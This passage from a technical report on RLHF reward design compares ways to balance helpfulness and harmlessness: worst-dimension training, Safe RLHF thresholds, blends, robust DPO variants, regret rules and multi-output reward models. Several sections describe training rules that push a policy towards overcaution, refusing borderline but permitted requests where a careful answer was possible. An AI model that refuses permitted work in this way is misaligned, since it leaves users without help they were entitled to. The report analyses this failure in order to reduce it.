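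Average training encourages this because another point of harmlessness is worth as much as a point of helpfulness, even when the policy is already very safe. A worst-case rule could help here because it stops rewarding harmlessness once that is no longer the lowest score. For this to work, the developer has to scale the scores so that "safe enough" is comparable with "helpful enough". If harmlessness scores are set too low relative to helpfulness scores, the rule will keep rewarding more caution, as it appears to have done in the best-of-K experiment.

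Applying the worst-case rule also requires helpfulness scores that are lower for generic advice on sensitive prompts. The helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF come mostly from ordinary requests, so a reward model trained on them may not have learned that such advice is unhelpful. Adding comparisons between a refusal and a careful answer to the same sensitive question would address this more directly than any change to the weights.

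Normalising rewards during training can amplify noise once the policy does well on the easy dimension. If nearly every sampled answer is equally harmless, the differences in harmlessness scores are mostly noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as real differences in helpfulness. Fixing the scale before training, using the starting model's answers, avoids this.

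### Where to put the minimum

The stages differ in cost, in how easily a developer can change the rule, and in what the developer must know beforehand:

| Stage | Added cost | Changing the rule later | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | Under 5% for the weights, plus specialists to estimate noise floors | Retrain the reward model and then the policy | Comparisons sorted by dimension |
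| Policy training | A score on every dimension for each sampled answer | Retrain the policy, unless it takes the trade-off from the prompt | Scores with a common scale and zero |
| Answer selection | About 3 times the time of a single answer for best-of-16, and 10 times for RMOD | Takes effect with the next request | The same, plus value functions for RMOD |

Distillation keeps most of RMOD's benefit at ordinary generation speed, but changing the rule then requires fine-tuning again. Training RMOD's value functions took about eight hours per pass over the data on one GPU.

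The choice also depends on why a dimension is weak. If the reward model measures harmlessness badly because other comparisons outnumber the harmlessness data, taking the minimum score across dimensions at a later stage makes the policy follow a bad score more closely, so the weakness needs correcting in reward training. If the model measures both dimensions well but the dimensions favour different answers, combining them into one score discards information that a later stage would need. A developer who expects such conflicts should train one reward model per dimension and leave the trade-off to the later stage. Worst-dimension reward training is then unnecessary, because each model has only one loss to minimise.

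Before committing to a training run, the developer can test the rule more cheaply by using it to select answers. The developer can sample 16 answers to each of about a thousand prompts, select the answer with the highest minimum score and the one with the highest mean score, and have people or an independent judge rate both on every dimension. If the answers selected by minimum score are rated worse, as they were on HH-RLHF, training a policy on the same scores will probably make the problem worse, because training can push the policy much further towards overrated answers than choosing among 16 samples can.

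## Thresholds, blends and separate scores as alternatives

Worst-dimension training has no level at which a dimension counts as good enough. It keeps moving weight to harmlessness as long as harmlessness has the highest loss, even if the model is already acceptably harmless and each further gain makes it much less helpful. Several other methods protect a weak dimension while avoiding this or another fault of using the minimum, but most require the developer to choose an extra number, such as a floor or a mixing weight.

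### A floor for one dimension

A threshold method requires a set level on one dimension and maximises another. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in policy training with two separate models. Crowdworkers ranked the same pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or harmful. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful answers.

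Rankings alone don't fix where zero lies on the cost scale, so the researchers added the term −log σ(s·C(x, y)) to the cost model's loss, where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. This has the same effect as comparing each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is 0. A positive cost then means "harmful", so a threshold on the cost has a clear meaning.

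The policy maximises its average reward subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, where a larger d demands a wider safety margin. The usual way to solve such a problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price for breaking the constraint:

min_θ max_{λ≥0} [ −J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ) ].

Here J_R is the average reward and J_C is the left side of the constraint. After each policy step, the algorithm updates the price by

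ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J_C(θ),

where α is a step size. It also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness has λ/(1 + λ).

These behave much like dimension weights, and the update is again multiplicative. In worst-dimension training, the ratio of the harmlessness weight to the helpfulness weight grows whenever harmlessness has the higher loss, but here it grows only while the average cost is above the floor. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, a J_C of 2 raises the harmlessness weight from 50% to 52%, and a J_C of −2 lowers it to 48%. Because the update is also scaled by λ, a small multiplier grows slowly. At λ = 0.1, a J_C of 2 raises λ by less than 1%, so a policy that becomes harmful late in training may stay harmful for a while.

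The same idea works for training a reward model. In the refusal example, where 20% of helpfulness labels and 70% of harmlessness labels favour refusing, suppose the developer minimises the helpfulness loss while keeping the harmlessness loss at or below 0.75. This gives p = 0.439, a helpfulness loss of 0.627 and a harmlessness weight of 48%. Worst-dimension training raises the harmlessness weight to 60% and the helpfulness loss to 0.693. But no model can meet a limit of 0.60, because the noise floor for harmlessness is 0.611. With that limit, the multiplier grows without bound, p moves to 0.7 and the helpfulness loss rises to 1.03. A threshold below the noise floor therefore gives a worse result than worst-dimension training.

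### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model much more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts that the previous model had failed on, so the multiplier can't be the only cause of the improvement.

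A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged their improvements smaller than those from Safe RLHF. In theory, if a policy can take any distribution over answers and can exceed the floor, some fixed weight gives the same solution as the constraint. The multiplier may therefore have helped mainly because it reached a weight the researchers hadn't tried, or because it changed the weight at useful moments in training.

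Asking about the two dimensions separately also improved the labels. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The constraint's main weakness is that it covers only the average. Dai and colleagues first wrote it to apply to every answer, then replaced it with an expectation because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. If 90% of a policy's answers have a cost of −3 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −1.2, so the policy meets a threshold of 0 although one answer in ten is badly harmful. The researchers lowered the threshold to −3 in the later rounds, which would rule out this policy but not one with a few terrible answers and many very safe ones.

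### Testing the floor before release

Meeting the floor in training doesn't guarantee meeting it afterwards, because the training average is only an estimate and optimisation favours policies for which it is too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test on held-out prompts. They first train the policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. They then sample answers to the m held-out prompts and calculate

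average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the chance of error that the developer accepts. If this upper bound is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.15, the standard deviation is 5, the threshold is 0 and δ is 10%. With 4,000 test answers the bound is −0.05, so the policy passes. With 1,000 answers it is +0.05, and the same policy fails for lack of evidence.

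In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, the method always returned a policy, and none of the policies broke the constraint on a large separate test set. A method that failed 10% of the time would pass 30 independent trials only about 4% of the time. In another experiment, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest of five thresholds and the new method met all five, but Chittepu and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

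The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which attackers' prompts may not. It also applies to the cost model's scores, not to actual harm, so a cost model that fails to detect some kind of harm will pass policies that produce it. Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe-or-harmful labels, so their threshold of 0 no longer marks the border between safe and harmful answers.

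### Mixing the average with the worst

A blend keeps the minimum's concern for the weakest dimension but gives the others some influence too. For losses, it minimises

(1 − α) · (mean loss) + α · (largest loss),

where α runs from 0 for average training to 1 for worst-dimension training. For accuracies, the mean and the lowest score take their places, and the developer picks the model with the higher total.

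In the opening example, model A had a mean accuracy of 73.3% and a lowest score of 58%, and model B had 73.0% and 70%. If a blend gives weight α to the lowest score and 1 − α to the mean, B wins once 12α, its advantage on the lowest score, exceeds (1 − α)/3, its disadvantage on the mean. This happens at α ≈ 2.7%, so almost any blend selects B. At that point harmlessness has a third of the remaining 97.3% of the weight plus the extra 2.7%, or 35% in total, the same share at which B overtook A under fixed weights.

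The mixing weight α matters more when raising the lowest score greatly reduces the mean. Suppose model C has a mean of 70% and a lowest score of 59%. The strict minimum selects C over A because C's lowest score is one point higher, while a blend selects C only if α is above 77%. In general, α/(1 − α) is the number of points of mean accuracy that the developer will give up to gain one point on the weakest dimension. At α = 50%, that number is one.

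A blend also limits how much weight a noisy dimension can receive. With two dimensions, the worse one can have at most (1 + α)/2 of the weight, or 60% at α = 20%, which is exactly enough to reach the minimax solution in the refusal example. In the lopsided version, where 1% of helpfulness labels and 51% of harmlessness labels favour refusing, the minimax solution needs 98% of the weight on harmlessness. The blend can put only 60% there, so it sets p to 0.31 instead of 0.5. The harmlessness loss is then 0.78 and the helpfulness loss 0.38, compared with 0.69 for both under the strict minimum.

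Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which DORO applied to training examples, is another compromise. Applied to dimensions, it averages the m largest of k losses. This equals the highest weighted average loss possible when no dimension's weight can exceed 1/m. Averaging the two lowest accuracies gives 69% for A and 72% for B. If a dimension is duplicated, however, the two lowest scores may both come from it, and the average then reflects only that dimension.

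Work on language models mostly applies CVaR to answers instead. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) train the policy on the average reward of its worst answers, using a single reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes worst-case training as the limit when the fraction of answers being averaged shrinks to zero. Training on the worst answers protects against rare bad ones, but only if the reward model gives them low scores. CVaR could usefully tighten a threshold. In the example where one answer in ten has a cost of 15, the average cost of the worst tenth is 15, so the policy would fail a limit on that average.

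### Looking ahead before choosing weights

A fixed mixing weight takes no account of whether more training on the worst dimension would help. Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, proposed Lookahead-DRO, which chooses the weights that should give the lowest worst loss after the next step. It predicts each loss from the matrix

M_ij = L_i − λ ⟨g_i, g_j⟩,

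where g_i is the gradient of loss i and λ is now the size of the imagined step. The entry M_ij is roughly the loss on dimension i after a step on dimension j. The algorithm looks for the weights w that minimise the largest entry of Mw, and if several sets of weights do equally well, it takes the most even one.

If the gradients don't interact, the algorithm reduces to worst-dimension training. If they are identical, all weights have the same effect, so it weights every dimension equally. It also uses equal weights if the worst dimension has a zero gradient and the others don't conflict strongly. A dimension labelled by coin flips would therefore stop gaining weight once the model had learned to score both responses in each pair equally, whereas ordinary multiplicative weights would eventually give it nearly all the weight. The gradient products take a lot of memory, so Michel and colleagues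 recalculate them only every 100 or 1,000 steps.

They tested the method on a language model trained on 39 languages with very different amounts of data. The results are perplexities (the exponential of the average loss per token), so lower is better. The relative figures are the percentage by which the shared model's perplexity exceeds that of a model trained on one language alone.

| Method | Mean perplexity | Worst perplexity | Mean relative excess | Worst relative excess |
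|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128 | 198 |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143 | 287 |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127 | 169 |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126 | 192 |

Group DRO greatly improved the worst raw perplexity but did worst relative to the specialists, because it concentrated on languages that are inherently hard to predict. Lookahead-DRO had the best averages, but its lead over equal sampling was small and its worst raw perplexity was the highest in the table. The researchers chose each model by its average validation loss, which may have favoured that pattern. Subtracting each specialist's loss gave the worst language the most protection in relative terms but required 39 extra models. In a separate experiment on images, the differences between methods shrank as the network grew.

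### Guarding against smaller changes

Instead of guarding against every possible weighting of the dimensions, a developer can restrict the worst case to data that resemble the training set:

min_θ max_{P: D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ} E_P[ℓ(θ)],

where P₀ is the training data, D measures how far another distribution P is from it, and ρ is the largest difference to guard against. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, built two forms of DPO on this objective, neither of which needs comparisons sorted by dimension.

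The first version measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, it weights each comparison in proportion to exp(ℓ_i/τ), where ℓ_i is the comparison's loss and a smaller τ makes the rule more pessimistic. At τ = 1, a comparison with a loss of 2.2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. The researchers used much lower values, and at τ = 0.01 a difference in loss of 0.05 multiplies the weight by about 150. Wrong labels tend to have high losses, so this version can bring back the noise problem at the level of individual comparisons.

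The second uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far the comparisons themselves would have to move. The practical version adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

ρ · √(mean of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²),

where ∇_z ℓ measures how sharply the loss changes with a small change to the comparison z. This discourages a policy from depending on details of the wording, but doesn't single out difficult examples.

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels from a mixture of two rewards, weighted 10% on anger and 90% on fear, and then tested it under other mixtures. Ordinary DPO did best close to the training mixture and got much worse as the weight moved towards anger, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on equally weighted pairs of value dimensions, such as truthfulness and complexity. They graded it on five objectives, at least three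 of which it hadn't trained on, using the same reward model that had supplied the labels. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. Protecting against a changed mixture would normally reduce performance on the original one, so an improvement on every objective suggests that the robust versions also worked as regularisation.

On general benchmarks, an 8B model trained with the Kullback–Leibler version (τ = 0.01) scored higher than one trained with DPO on instruction following (0.75 versus 0.62) but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44).

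Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the learned parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. The rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) identifies a gap in the proof, which applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the same data. The paper supplies the missing step and, under further technical conditions, proves the n^(−1/2) rate for both methods. The slower rate came from the method of proof, and robustness doesn't require it.

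### Regret instead of the worst reward

Another option is to assume that the reward model is wrong by a limited amount and train the policy for the worst such error. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the usual version is too pessimistic. Let r_i be the learned score of answer i to a prompt, let π_i be the policy's probability of giving it, and let the errors across all answers add up to at most δ. The usual version maximises

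Σ_i π_i r_i − δ max_i π_i,

which penalises concentration on any answer, whatever its rank. Wang and colleagues minimise the largest regret instead, meaning the gap between the policy and the best policy under the same errors. This is equivalent to maximising

Σ_i π_i r_i − max_i (r_i − δπ_i).

Suppose three answers have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. The usual rule splits the probability equally between the first two. The regret rule gives the first 75% and the second 25%, because it favors the second only to the extent that it could plausibly be the better answer. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the answers correctly, the regret rule never gives a lower true reward than the usual rule. Like excess loss, the regret rule compares performance with what was achievable, but it protects against errors in a single score and ignores dimensions.

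The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF prompts against a small reward model and graded it with a stronger one. The graded improvement peaked at 1.43 for the regret rule, 1.27 for the same reinforcement learning method without a correction, and 0.79 for the usual worst-case rule, averaged over five runs. A simpler version of the regret rule reached only 1.17. The best version let δ grow as the policy moved away from its starting point. The researchers used the stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the other settings, but a developer who had such a model might prefer to train the policy against it directly.

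### Keeping one score per dimension

Any method that produces a single reward score must settle conflicts between dimensions before policy training starts. A reward model with several outputs can postpone this. The best-known example is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Its developers froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained a linear layer to predict 19 ratings, such as honesty and verbosity, from that model's internal representation. A second small network, the gate, sets each rating's weight in the final score based on the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench.

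When the network is frozen and each output has its own parameters, changing the honesty output has no effect on the helpfulness loss, so any positive weights lead to the same outputs and worst-dimension training offers no benefit. *IntelliAsk* (2026) can therefore train one small network per objective on the plain sum of their losses without neglecting any of them. However, the frozen network may not represent a dimension well enough to predict it. If the developer trains that network too, the dimensions compete for its capacity, and the weights matter.

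*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a single-score output on comparisons together with separate outputs on ratings. Its 8B model matched ArmoRM with about 20,000 rated samples instead of 585,000, but the model still uses a gate to combine the ratings. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes the plain mean of five scores, so each one visibly contributes a fifth. But an answer with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 then averages 0.74 and beats an answer with 0.7 on everything. A learned gate can make the same kind of trade unnoticed, because its weights change from prompt to prompt.

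The final score may also have an unusual scale. *reward-lens* (2026) found that the scores of two answers typically differ by 4 to 10 for a Skywork reward model and by 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the better answer by only 1.6, while a gap of 4 multiplies them by e^40. A developer who replaces one model with the other therefore has to reset the penalty.

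A developer who keeps separate scores still has to choose between dimensions. MGDA looks for changes to the policy that improve every dimension, which requires no ranking of their importance, but eventually improving one dimension means worsening another. For the earlier borderline request, the mean selected the refusal and the minimum selected the careful answer. The harmlessness scores were 4 for the refusal, 3 for the careful answer and 0 for the full answer, so maximising helpfulness with a harmlessness floor of 2 also selects the careful answer, but a floor of 3.5 selects the refusal and a floor of 0 selects the full answer. Even if users state their own trade-off, as with MAESTRO, the developer decides which trade-offs to accept. Keeping the scores separate lets the developer see these consequences before choosing a rule, and change the rule later without collecting new comparisons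 or retraining the reward model.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the developer needs | What it guarantees | Effect of a noisy dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-dimension training | Comparisons sorted by dimension | Lowest possible worst loss, if the losses are convex | Attracts most of the weight |
| Threshold with a multiplier | A floor, and a score with a meaningful zero | An average above the floor, if training converges and the floor is achievable | Attracts weight without limit if the floor is out of reach |
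| Threshold with a held-out test | The same, plus unused prompts | A chosen limit on the risk of returning a policy that misses the floor, as the cost model measures it | Can lead to "No Solution Found" |
| Blend, or CVaR over dimensions | Sorted comparisons, and a mixing weight or fraction | The best value of the chosen compromise, if the losses are convex | Attracts weight up to a fixed cap |
| Lookahead-DRO | Sorted comparisons and gradient products | None for deep networks | Loses its extra weight once its gradient vanishes |
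| Kullback–Leibler DPO | A pessimism setting, but no dimension labels | Protection against data close to the training set, approximately | Gives individual wrong labels more weight |
| Wasserstein DPO | A penalty size, but no dimension labels | Protection against small changes to the comparisons, approximately | Gets no extra weight, but wrong labels remain |
| Regret rule | A limit on reward errors, ideally set with a stronger model | Lowest worst-case regret within that limit, in the exact version | Distorts the single score, and the rule can't tell which dimension is at fault |
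| Separate scores | Ratings or comparisons for each dimension | None until someone chooses how to combine them | Affects only its own score until the scores are combined |
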